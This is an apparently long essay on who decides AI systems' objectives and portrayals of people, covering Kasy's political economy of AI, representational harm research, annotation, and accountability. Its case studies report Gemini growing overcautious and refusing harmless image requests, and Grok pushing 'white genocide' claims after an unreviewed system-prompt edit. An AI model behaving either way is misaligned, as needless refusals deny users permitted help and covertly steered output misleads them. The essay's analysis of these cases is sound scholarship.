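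None of these figures is a reliable estimate of what happened in Florida. The method assumes that, among defendants with the same race, sex, age, criminal record and type of charge, differences in scores were unrelated to anything else that affected jail time. In slides from February 2021, Abebe and Kasy called this assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration".

A researcher who uses this method also has to make moral choices before calculating anything: which outcome matters, how to measure inequality, and whether to count only applicants or the whole country. Kasy and Abebe list these choices as the first step of an audit. Listing them is more honest than leaving them implicit, but the auditor is now choosing an objective too.

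Some researchers have made reducing inequality the system's objective. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) developed a method for choosing the interventions that most reduce an existing disparity. For example, an employer with too few women applicants could use it to decide which careers fairs to attend. They demonstrated the method on a hypothetical allocation of funds to New York City's public schools. The same mathematics that maximises profit can be used to reduce inequality, provided that someone with a budget chooses that objective.

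### Whose interests count

Kasy and Abebe also propose working backwards from a system's decisions to the priorities that would justify them. They borrow the welfare weight, ω, from the economics of taxation. It is how much society values an extra unit of income (or another outcome) for a particular person. Someone who cares about equality gives poor people higher weights. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, notes that some work in law and economics simply adds up money, which gives an extra euro the same weight whether it goes to a billionaire or a starving person.

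A decision-maker who wanted to maximise weighted benefits minus costs would say yes to people with facts X whenever

ω(X) × E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X] > c

Rearranging this gives the weights that would make an observed set of decisions the best ones:

- If the answer is yes, ω(X) > c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X].
- If the answer is no, ω(X) < c / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X].

Suppose a city pays $2,000 for each place on a training course. The course would raise Maria's income by $4,000 and Tom's by $1,000, but the city gives a place to Tom and not to Maria. If the city gives places only when the benefit exceeds the cost, it must value each extra dollar for Tom at more than $2 (2,000 / 1,000) and each extra dollar for Maria at less than $0.50 (2,000 / 4,000). The city is acting as if a dollar for Tom were worth more than four times as much as a dollar for Maria. Its officials may never have thought this, but they would have to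 believe something like it to defend the decision by comparing benefits with costs.

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen had already worked out weights of this kind for classification systems in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019). In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight later turned the idea into a statistical method for estimating the values consistent with a programme's actual allocations. Kasy and Abebe go further and propose the weights as one measure of people's effective social power.

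Such weights are useful for describing whom a system favours, but they are a doubtful measure of power. A hospital that spends heavily on premature babies gives them very high weights, though the babies have no power over the hospital. Weights can also reflect mistakes. The care-management tool that predicted costs would imply low weights for very sick patients with small bills, even though its manufacturer was willing to work on a different target.

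Most importantly, the formula covers only the people a system decides about, so it leaves out the owner who keeps the profit. If an employer hires whoever is most profitable, the weights will be high for productive applicants, which wrongly suggests that those applicants hold the power. Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose the objective, but the weights can't show this without separate evidence about who owns the data and who controls the algorithm.

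### The means of prediction

In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, so someone has to choose the reward. He argues that in a capitalist economy this choice usually belongs to the owners of the resources needed to build AI. He calls these resources the means of prediction, after Marx's "means of production", and lists four: data, computing infrastructure, technical expertise and energy.

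In the book, Kasy rejects two common ways of describing harm from AI. The first is as a conflict between humans and machines, whereas he thinks the important conflicts are between people with different interests. The second is the engineer's view that a harmful system must be badly optimised. A social media algorithm that promotes outrage because outrage sells advertisements is working as its owners intended, and so is an insurer's algorithm that screens out people likely to develop chronic illnesses. Engineering these algorithms better would serve their owners and make matters worse for everyone else.

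Kasy doesn't expect much from appeals to the conscience of engineers and managers, because their jobs require them to pursue profit. Critics of technodeterminism usually want to blame the designers instead of the algorithm, but Kasy thinks most designers have little freedom to choose another objective.

In a research brief from January 2026, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy explains why control over language models has become so concentrated. He cites a formula from researchers at Google DeepMind for a model's average prediction error, L, given its size, N, and the amount of text it learns from, D:

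L(N, D) = L₀ + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

L₀ is the error that no amount of data or computing can remove, and a and b are constants. Larger models and more data both help, but with diminishing returns. A company needs about 12 times as much data to halve the part of the error that comes from limited data, and a model about eight times as large to halve the part that comes from limited model size. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and spent much of it on computing. Kasy says this race has made it impossible for non-commercial organisations to compete.

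Kasy also argues that people can't regain control by owning their personal data. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which publicly visible facts predict a disease. Each patient could reasonably agree to share their medical records under differential privacy, since sharing would not expose them. But once the insurer has learned the pattern, it can refuse cover to everyone who fits it, including people who never shared anything. Because of such effects on third parties, which economists call externalities, he concludes that people need to govern data collectively.

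The argument about computing power fits the standard fairness cases less well. COMPAS was a questionnaire with a scoring formula, built by a small company called Northpointe. The company needed data and expertise, but the score mattered because a sheriff and judges already had the power to jail people. Kasy allows for this when he writes that, more generally, those with social power determine the objectives in criminal justice, education or medicine. Owning the means of prediction is then only one way to control the objective. Data matters more consistently than computing power. Car dealers owned no part of CarCorp's system, but they limited what the company could optimise by withholding data on their decisions.

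### Who should choose instead

Kasy's remedy is democratic control, meaning that people affected by a system's decisions should have a say in its objective. His practical reason is that owners who pursue their own interests won't maximise everyone's welfare, and his moral reason is that people have a right to determine their own fate. He suggests applying democratic control in workplaces and other institutions as well as in national politics, and discusses two arrangements, sortition and liquid democracy. In sortition, a random selection of affected people meets regularly, hears evidence and decides, much like a jury. In liquid democracy, everyone can vote on an issue or delegate their vote to anyone they like.

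The book has no detailed plan, and COMPAS shows why one would be hard to write. Florida's voters elect their sheriffs, and elected legislators had encouraged the use of risk scores. Kasy replies that a vote every four years gives people too little control. But a random panel of Broward residents would probably include few people who had been in jail, and might well prefer an objective that detained more defendants. A panel of defendants would leave out victims and taxpayers, who also have an interest in the result. Democratic control determines who may choose the objective, but it doesn't guarantee that they will choose a more equal outcome.

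In his review of Kasy's book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the economist David Autor (2026) raises the objection that AI may not need a political economy of its own, because markets already discipline companies. Breakfast cereal makers also use data and expertise, and consumers who dislike their products can stop buying them. Autor thinks Kasy answers this well by comparing AI to enclosure, the historical conversion of common land into private property. Companies have trained models on writing, pictures and personal data that people put online without payment, and now own the result. Autor accepts that the originals are still online, but considers this practically meaningless if the models replace the illustrators and translators who made them.

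Enclosure made farming more productive while impoverishing small farmers, so the comparison doesn't imply that AI is useless. But the comparison does little to explain a risk score, since no one took a common resource from the people of Broward County. A simpler and better reply to the market objection in that case is that the sheriff's office was Northpointe's customer, and defendants couldn't choose another vendor. In his brief, Kasy also calls predictive incarceration a glaring case of social harm that markets don't remedy.

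Autor also points out that Kasy never fully addresses whether his arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general. Much of the book seems to apply generally. A bank that trained its loan officers to maximise profit without AI would create the same conflict between owners and applicants. Kasy's argument can still be right, but the choice of remedy depends on whether the problem is specific to AI. If the problem is corporate power, competition law, taxes and stronger unions may do more good than a panel that votes on objective functions.

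Law and public pressure also limit what owners can choose. Kasy accepts this, and most of his practical advice depends on it. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott, journalists can embarrass a company, and legislators and courts can change what is profitable, as the government did in the subsidy example. These limits vary over time. American federal agencies gave lenders and employers more freedom to choose their objectives when they retreated from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026.

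Kasy's assumption that companies act mainly for profit is harder to test. In *The Political Economy of AI*, he says that if it is correct, corporate ethics must be either cosmetic or a means to some other end, such as avoiding lawsuits or bad press. Almost any decent act by a company can be explained that way afterwards. To distinguish such motives from real ethical concern, a researcher would need cases in which a company gave up money for a fairer system when outsiders were unlikely to notice.

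In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, the philosopher Tao (2026) agrees that power shapes objectives but doubts that knowing the objective is enough. A neural network trained to predict exam results may rely on patterns that no one could infer from its stated purpose, and publishing its data and code won't necessarily make it intelligible. Kasy plays down differences between algorithms, writing in a passage that Autor quotes that they "will all give roughly the same predictions". Research on model multiplicity contradicts this, both for predictions about individuals and for the gaps between groups.

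Tao also argues that Kasy's framework suits systems that make predictions to inform an existing decision, such as whom to hire, better than it suits systems that generate text and images or act on their own. Persuasive text, synthetic media and personalised misinformation could change what citizens believe before any panel meets to choose an objective. Democratic control would then depend on public debate that the owners' products had already influenced. This supports Kasy's view that it matters who owns AI, but gives him less reason to be confident that deliberation can fix the problem.

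### Is criticism of biased models a decoy?

*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) uses sociology to reach a conclusion similar to Kasy's. Using a framework by Erik Olin Wright, Balch separates state power, economic power and "social power", which comes from people's ability to cooperate voluntarily. He argues that efforts to make individual algorithms fairer have failed because economic power dominates the other two. Even free software, which volunteers can write and share, depends on large companies. Meta and Google maintain or fund the best-known machine learning libraries, and Nvidia makes the hardware. But Balch's diagram of these power relations is based on his own judgement, and he doesn't measure how strong any of the relations are.

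Balch considers technical reform important but inadequate, whereas Vertesi, boyd and colleagues argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026) that it can help the industry. Vertesi and boyd had both worked with Selbst on the framing trap. Now the group wants researchers to study financiers, boards, data centres and deals between companies. They call the larger enterprise these belong to the "Project of AI", and the people and companies who run it "AI brokers".

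They use "decoy" for a topic that draws critics' attention away from this network while helping to build it. The brokers create some decoys on purpose, but well-meaning critics create others. The paper describes five:

- The ontological decoy is the debate about what AI really is. Vertesi and colleagues think brokers benefit from keeping the word vague, because it can then cover almost anything that needs funding. In 2023, many academics, charities and start-ups felt they had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI in order to get money.
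- The inevitability decoy is the belief that AI is coming whatever anyone does. It makes risky investments look necessary, especially when people describe a race between the United States and China. Consulting affected communities about a planned system can reinforce the belief if they may only discuss its details.
- The disruption decoy is the argument over how many jobs AI will replace. While people debate it, companies can present ordinary lay-offs and offshoring as the result of new technology, and a few firms can gain power over whole industries.
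- The safety decoy covers discussion of technical safeguards and of threats to human survival that leaves the companies' power unexamined. It can make AI companies seem to be the people best placed to protect everyone from AI.
- The regulatory decoy appears when powerful companies seek rules that favour them. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would issue a limited number of licences to developers. Such rules can keep out newer competitors.

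Vertesi and colleagues include biased models in their argument, though not as a separate decoy. They call the harms reprehensible and say they don't want to belittle research on them. But they worry that a researcher who exposes a biased hiring model encourages its maker to sell a less biased one, and that everyone then discusses the product instead of who financed it. Narayanan's account of "responsible AI" programmes and hiring vendors' bias audits gives this worry some support.

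The paper objects to treating AI as a thing with its own powers, but then treats the "Project of AI" in much the same way, as something that "commands and conceals" changes in the economy. Vertesi and colleagues warn against focusing on chief executives, because boards, investors and financial officers constrain them, and they describe responsibility as spread across a network that can rearrange itself when anyone examines one part. This account may be accurate, but it obscures who did what nearly as much as blaming the algorithm does.

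Showing that companies benefit from a debate also doesn't prove that the debate is mistaken. OpenAI could gain from public fear of dangerous AI whether or not the danger is real. To find out whether it is real, people have to study how the systems behave, but those who accept the decoy argument learn to distrust that kind of technical question.

It is also unclear what would count against the argument. Vertesi and colleagues say misdirection can be unintentional, so evidence of critics' good faith doesn't refute them. They treat Altman's support for regulation under President Biden and his later support for deregulation under President Trump as signs of the same strategy. New open-source models might disrupt the network, but large companies might also absorb them. Since the argument is compatible with all of these possibilities, Vertesi and colleagues need to specify what evidence would contradict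 it.

Researchers could test the claim that criticism of bias helps the companies criticised. If it does, a company whose product is exposed as biased should later attract more investment, win more contracts or face lighter regulation than similar companies that escaped attention. Amazon's decision to scrap its biased CV-screening tool is some evidence against this, although losing one internal tool hardly affected Amazon's power. A fair test would require following many companies for several years, which the paper doesn't attempt.

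The other claim is that attention to bias displaces attention to ownership. Researchers could test this by following the same journalists, academics and legislators over time to see whether those who start working on biased models become less likely to investigate mergers, investors and data centres. If they became more likely to, that would suggest that interest in bias leads to interest in ownership.

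Vertesi and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for treating harm largely as a product design problem and for often letting companies assess the risks of their own systems. They prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which designates the most powerful technology companies as "gatekeepers" and regulates how they deal with other businesses, though they think it is partly meant to help European companies build a rival industry. The same legislature passed both laws, so its concern with faults in AI products did not stop it from regulating the power of the companies that sell them.

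## Who decides how AI systems portray people

Companies also own systems that write about people or draw them, but it is harder to find out what anyone decided about the results. An investigator can work out why a lender refused someone by obtaining the target variable its developers picked and the cut-off its managers set. An image generator has no cut-off for how many of the doctors it draws should be women. Its developers make many smaller decisions, often for other reasons, and the harm depends on what the pictures mean to the people who see them.

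### Portrayals without a cut-off

Suppose that 40 per cent of the doctors in a country are women, and that 1,000 people there ask an image generator for "a doctor". If it always draws the most likely kind of doctor, every picture shows a man. If the developers make it match the country's workforce, about 400 pictures show women, and if they want an even split, 500 do. They could also aim for the worldwide proportions. None of the pictures is wrong on its own, and someone who asks for only one can't tell which policy the developers chose, or whether they chose one.

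*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes several ways to look for representational harm, including counting. Researchers who count have found image searches that present women as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". Others judge outputs one at a time, because an animal label on a photograph of a person can be racist regardless of the averages. Some look for omissions, such as a labelling system with no label for non-binary people.

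A credit-scoring model represents people only as more or less likely to repay, while a chatbot can describe any group in any context. It may explain a religious custom, adapt its advice to the groups it infers a user belongs to, or play a tutor or companion from a particular group. Nobody at the company that develops the chatbot could approve every such portrayal in advance.

A common remedy is to make portrayals more accurate. Researchers survey a group, train a model to reproduce its members' answers, and test how closely it does so. Engelmann and Susser think this helps detect problems but can't settle them. Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. These results roughly matched the American workforce, but they arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Accuracy also requires someone with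 the authority to say what a group is like, although its members disagree with one another and change their minds.

Engelmann and Susser prefer to ask whether a portrayal helps or hinders people in taking part in society as equals, a standard they take from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. They say the public has to debate what this requires, because no formula can determine it, and they accept that less accurate pictures may reduce users' trust in a system. Their standard explains well why the doctor pictures matter. It is less useful to a developer who has to choose a default before the debate is over, since people who accept the standard could defend either 400 women or 500.

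### Harmful to whom?

Researchers have often measured portrayals without saying what was wrong with them. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology, all available before May 2020. They found that 16 per cent gave only a vague motivation or none, and that 32 per cent had no apparent moral motivation, often citing system performance instead. Even papers with a clear motivation often didn't explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. One mentioned the risk of "perpetuating problematic biases in important societal contexts" without identifying the biases or whom they would hurt.

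Papers used the phrase "racial bias" for several different problems. Some used it when software associated African American names with unpleasant words, or gave different emotional scores to sentences containing those names. Others used it when software that detects abuse rated tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first kind of software may spread an insulting idea about black people, while an abuse detector may lead a platform to delete what black people write. Someone who wants to complain needs to know which happened, because the two complaints may have to go to different companies.

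The survey also supports part of the charge of technodeterminism, with better evidence than a count of verbs could provide. Nearly all the papers looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in its data. Only a few examined how people had defined the task, instructed the annotators who label data, or chosen the measure of success. The survey covers research on language technology up to 2020, so it doesn't show that the whole field still works this way.

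Blodgett and colleagues also retell an anecdote from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. An Apple employee who was working on Siri's speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". If this one employee's recollection is right, a paper comparing error rates would have shown the disparity but not the boss's reason for it.

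Later work has tried to define the harms more carefully. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" consists of certain words, has the purpose of making a request, and may have the effect that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues likewise separate what an output does from its effects in the world. They count it as a representational harm when the effects include strengthening an unjust social hierarchy, and they define three kinds of output that can do this:

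- Stereotyping treats a group's members as alike and different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership.
- Demeaning takes power or standing from a group by presenting it as different, without making the trait a test of membership.
- Erasure ignores differences that matter socially, as when a chatbot denies that anyone is really bisexual.

Separating outputs from effects is useful because reading outputs doesn't reveal every effect. To learn whether people withdraw from public debate because of how systems describe them, researchers have to study the people. But speech act theory was developed for speakers who have purposes, and a chatbot's insult may serve nobody's purpose. Corvi and colleagues classify such outputs as "system behaviors", which lets them describe a harm precisely without asking who trained or released the system.

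*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a researcher has to decide before measuring even one kind of harm. It lists six things that anyone who alleges erasure should specify, for example when a chatbot summarises a meeting and leaves out what one employee said.

| What to specify | In the meeting example |
|---|---|
| Who or what disappears | The employee's contribution |
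| Where to look for it | The summary |
| What information the output should reflect | The transcript of the meeting |
| A better alternative | A summary that includes the contribution |
| The social pattern that makes the alternative better | Colleagues at the firm have long ignored what women say |
| How the output plays something down | It omits the contribution entirely |

The transcript matters because a summary can't fairly be blamed for omitting something nobody said. Since every summary omits something, the social pattern also matters in deciding which omissions are a problem. Two careful researchers could judge either one differently.

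Companies that want to test their own products have many measures available. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, counted 104 that signal representational harm. But in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate language models for these harms, and found no public dataset or tool that more than one or two of them used. One interviewee had tried a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. The same person pointed out that after a test produces a number, someone must decide "when will this number become problematic?"

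Several interviewees gave low priority to harms they didn't know how to fix. That is understandable when staff are short of time, but it means a company's list of known harms depends partly on what remedies it has available. Harvey and colleagues received few replies to their invitations and don't claim to know how common any of this is. Public tests also have gaps. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) notes that earlier studies each examined one type of bias through one kind of task, so a model that does well on one of them may still stereotype people in another setting.

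### Categories, filters and annotators

People begin to decide how a system will portray others when they choose its categories. In 2015, hundreds of Indigenous people in North America lost their Facebook accounts because the company's software did not recognise their names as real. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, accept that unbalanced training data may have contributed. Adding more Indigenous names might have reduced the errors, but it would not have answered their other questions about who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all.

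Developers also filter the text they train language models on. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters meant to improve data quality can remove much of what members of a group write about themselves and leave more of what poorly informed outsiders write about them. Developers can also use blocklists, which stop a system from using certain words. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that a blocklist intended to prevent hateful speech can also prevent conversations about race. The engineer who adds a word to the list is probably thinking about insults and may never hear from a user who wanted to discuss racism.

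Decisions about how to label data are often better documented, because somebody has to tell the annotators what to do. Miceli and colleagues argue that much research exaggerates annotators' freedom by treating their own prejudices as the main danger. They point out that managers and clients tell annotators what counts as the right answer, and that a crowdworker who ignores instructions risks a ban from the platform. Some of the workers they interviewed were in no position to object, including a retired woman in Venezuela who labelled data to supplement a pension worth one US dollar a month.

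Most of the direct evidence comes from Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, who did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In one project in Sofia, a client wanted labelled photographs for a facial recognition product for mobile phones. Its emailed instructions told annotators to draw a box around each face and choose from these options:

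- Sex: male or female.
- Age: baby, boy or girl, man or woman, old man or old woman, with boundaries at 2, 16 and 65.
- Ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican.

The company in Sofia hired only refugees and migrants from the Middle East, a region missing from the client's list of ethnicities. Yet the annotators told the researchers the work was easy. One of them, Ali, who also managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes to show how anyone could tell whether she was over 65. When annotators were unsure, they asked the client. The company's founder said of clients, "we usually obey everything that they say".

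In Buenos Aires, a potential client gave annotators more freedom by sending video of a petrol station and asking them to count the vehicles using their own categories. The annotators found this uncomfortable, and the analyst in charge of quality said they tried to guess what the client would value most, so the client influenced the labels even without specifying the categories.

The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and limited English made some of the interviews in Sofia difficult. Their fieldwork therefore shows that a client can fix the categories and that annotators may come to see them as obvious, but not how often this happens elsewhere. An experiment that Blodgett and colleagues cite gives firmer evidence that instructions affect labels. Annotators who had been told about differences between dialects were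 significantly less likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. The people who write such instructions can therefore change what an abuse detector learns, even if the annotators stay the same.

Even so, the person who wrote the email in Sofia may not have chosen the ethnic categories in it. Miceli and colleagues found that reviewers, team leaders, quality analysts and sometimes outside consultants worked between annotators and clients, and they found almost no record of who had decided what. The categories may have come from an older dataset or a customer's request, and an investigator would have to ask the client to find out.

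### Whose ratings count

After training a chatbot on a large body of text, developers commonly train it further on human ratings. People compare or score possible answers, and the developers train a second model to predict these ratings. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Engelmann and Susser point out that a developer can recruit a varied group of raters and still lose their disagreements by averaging their ratings.

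In a hypothetical case, ten people rate two descriptions of a religious festival from 1 to 5. Two of the raters belong to the community that celebrates it.

| | Each of the eight outsiders | Each of the two community members | Average of all ten | Average with equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Description B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

If the developers average all the ratings, they will train the chatbot to prefer description A, which both community members dislike. If they give the two groups equal weight, the chatbot will learn to prefer description B. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developers' choice of formula.

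Giving the community more weight solves only part of the problem. Two members might disagree, perhaps because only one is devout, and the developers would again have to average their views, pick one, or train the chatbot to present both. They would also have to decide who counts as a member. Engelmann and Susser note that a company which invites the public to take part can still choose the participants, limit what they discuss and ignore their conclusions. They still value such exercises because they expose choices that a claim of accuracy would hide.

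*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes how further training can also make models portray groups one-dimensionally, which is especially harmful to people who have long been portrayed that way. A developer could cause this unintentionally, by rewarding the kind of answer that most raters like.

### Google's Gemini

In February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people, then turned the feature off about three weeks later. Some pictures of historical scenes had been inaccurate, and Gemini had refused some harmless requests. In explaining what went wrong, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, was unusually informative about what the company had wanted.

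In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) writes that Google tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known faults of such tools, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and wanted it to suit users all over the world. Someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would probably not want to see people of only one ethnicity, so the company tuned Gemini to show a range. If a user specified "a white veterinarian with a dog", or asked for a particular historical setting, Gemini was supposed to follow the request.

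Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people didn't exclude requests that clearly shouldn't produce one, and over time the model became much more cautious than Google had intended. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong" and said the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in a note to staff that NPR reviewed, calling the responses unacceptable and promising structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). His list suggests he saw a problem in how Google approved its products as well as in how it had tuned this one.

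Raghavan wrote "we" when he described launching and tuning the feature, but he made the model the subject when he described how it grew too cautious and began to "overcompensate". The second description may be a fair summary of what engineers observed, but it leaves out what they had done to make the model so cautious.

He also didn't explain how the tuning for variety worked. Engineers might have changed the model through training or added words to users' requests before the model received them. He didn't say who approved the approach or whether testers had seen the faulty pictures before launch. If they had, the main decision was to release the feature anyway; otherwise, it was how much to test. Without these details, an outsider can hold Google responsible but can't say much about where in the company things went wrong.

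Google's staff had noticed that an image generator might show only one kind of person, and they acted on it. In terms of the doctor example, they replaced the most likely picture with a more varied set, but they also applied this policy when the user or the historical record had already determined what the people should look like. The case therefore can't be explained simply by designers ignoring minorities.

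### xAI's Grok

Developers can also change how a chatbot portrays people without retraining it, by editing its system prompt. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company gives the model with each conversation, and users do not usually see it.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting about "white genocide" and alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies and values.

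xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its process for reviewing prompts. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, the company promised to publish its system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without a review, and to have a team watch for problems around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

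In its statement, xAI disclosed roughly what someone had instructed Grok to do in May and when, but not why. According to Neowin, the company also did not disclose who made the change. Around the same time, Grok also produced responses questioning the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. xAI had not clarified whether this was connected with the new prompt, according to The Decoder (2025).

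"Unauthorised" means that an employee or someone else with access broke xAI's rules. The company is still responsible for a review process that people could evade, especially after a similar incident three months earlier. A bank would likewise face questions about its controls if a cashier stole from customers.

The Grok case also shows that portrayals aren't always hard to trace. This one can be traced to a particular piece of text and a specific date and time. Outsiders don't know who was responsible or why, though xAI may well know. The obstacle here is secrecy, which companies can do more about than complexity. xAI published its prompts, which let outsiders compare versions and spot a suspicious instruction, though prompts don't show what the model learned in training.

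### Published statements of intent

Some developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, outside developers and users. It said that if it instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

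OpenAI's restraint is reasonable, but the company still has to decide how its models portray people. If a user asks for a story about a nurse without specifying the nurse's sex, there is no instruction to follow, and how the model portrays the nurse depends largely on how OpenAI trained it.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic had moved in a similar direction in January with a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company replaced a list of separate principles with reasons for the behaviour it wants, kept some firm rules for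 especially high-stakes cases, and uses the document in training.

These documents help critics hold a developer to account, because they can collect portrayals that seem to conflict with the company's stated intentions and ask it to explain. But broad values are harder to test portrayals against than detailed rules. Two developers could be equally committed to honesty and still disagree about whether pictures of doctors should reflect today's workforce. One might think that showing groups in equal numbers misleads people, while the other might think that a picture of one imaginary doctor implies nothing about the workforce.

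A statement of intentions also doesn't record what staff did. To explain a particular stereotype, an investigator would want to know which texts staff filtered out, whom they hired to rate answers, how they combined the ratings and what they saw in testing before release. Raghavan's account made Google's intentions for Gemini fairly clear, but the pictures still went wrong.

### The order on "woke AI"

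Attention to developers comes from more than one side of politics. Much of the research on portrayals aims to protect groups with little power, but an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 also holds developers responsible for a model's slant. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), he objected to ideological biases or social agendas "built into AI models" and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive ideologies.

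According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, the language models that federal agencies buy must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in the models' outputs. The president allowed exceptions for national security systems. Companies can still sell models with any slant to private customers.

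On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the president's budget director, issued the Office of Management and Budget memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which told agencies how to carry out the order. He wanted models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. According to GovExec (2025), agencies also had to review existing contracts and update their internal rules by 11 March 2026. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) adds that the guidance also covers image and voice tools, and that it mentions "woke" only when citing the order's title.

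The memo was in effect when the deadline passed. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. If she is right, the government has made developers responsible for bias while relying on them for much of the evidence about it.

Suppose one company leaves its image generator alone, and it draws only male doctors because men were more common in the training pictures. Another company adjusts its generator so that half the doctors are women. The second company faces more risk under the order's ban on intentional slant, because only it has plainly encoded a judgement on purpose, even though the first company's pictures are further from the real workforce. The first might still fail the order's truth-seeking requirement, depending on how an agency applies it.

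Trump's officials and the researchers who study stereotypes agree that developers influence how a model portrays people. They disagree about which portrayals are distorted and whether a developer who leaves a pattern in place has made a choice. Finding out who set a default can't settle which portrayals are distorted, but it can help determine whether leaving a pattern in place was a choice, if the records show that staff knew about the pattern and discussed whether to change it.

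## How blaming the system changes who is held responsible

An investigator may find out exactly who chose a target variable or a cut-off, and the public may still blame the software. Critics of technodeterminism say that this protects the people who made the decision. Testing that claim means checking whether people blame an employer less when a program makes the decision. Suppose people rate an employer's blame at 80 out of 100 when one of its managers rejects women for a job. If a program rejects the women instead, people might rate the program's blame at 40 and the employer's still at 80, in which case using the program has not protected the employer. If they rate the employer's blame at only 60, using the program has protected the employer, even if nobody blames the program.

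### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable when they rely on computers. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she holds that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it by doing something wrong, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the four barriers to machine learning.

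| Barrier | How it gets in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contributed that nobody can tell whose fault the harm was | A firm builds a hiring tool on a model that another company trained |
| "Bugs" | Developers present errors as unavoidable | Engineers dismiss a missed tumour as part of the expected error rate |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop looking for anyone else | A newspaper reports that an algorithm refused a loan |
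| Ownership without liability | Companies claim rights over software but disclaim responsibility for it | A vendor cites trade secrets to refuse an independent audit |

CarCorp's cut-off at 500 is an example of the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now routinely build on other companies' models and code, so someone who contributed to a hiring tool may never have heard of it. Cooper and colleagues still think investigators can trace such harms with enough technical work. Where tracing fails, they suggest strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody can prove fault.

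Their example of a "bug" is a model that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, as its engineers promised. The engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as one of the errors they expected. But someone decided that the model was accurate enough to use on patients, and the fact that it performs as promised doesn't justify that decision to a person whose cancer it missed.

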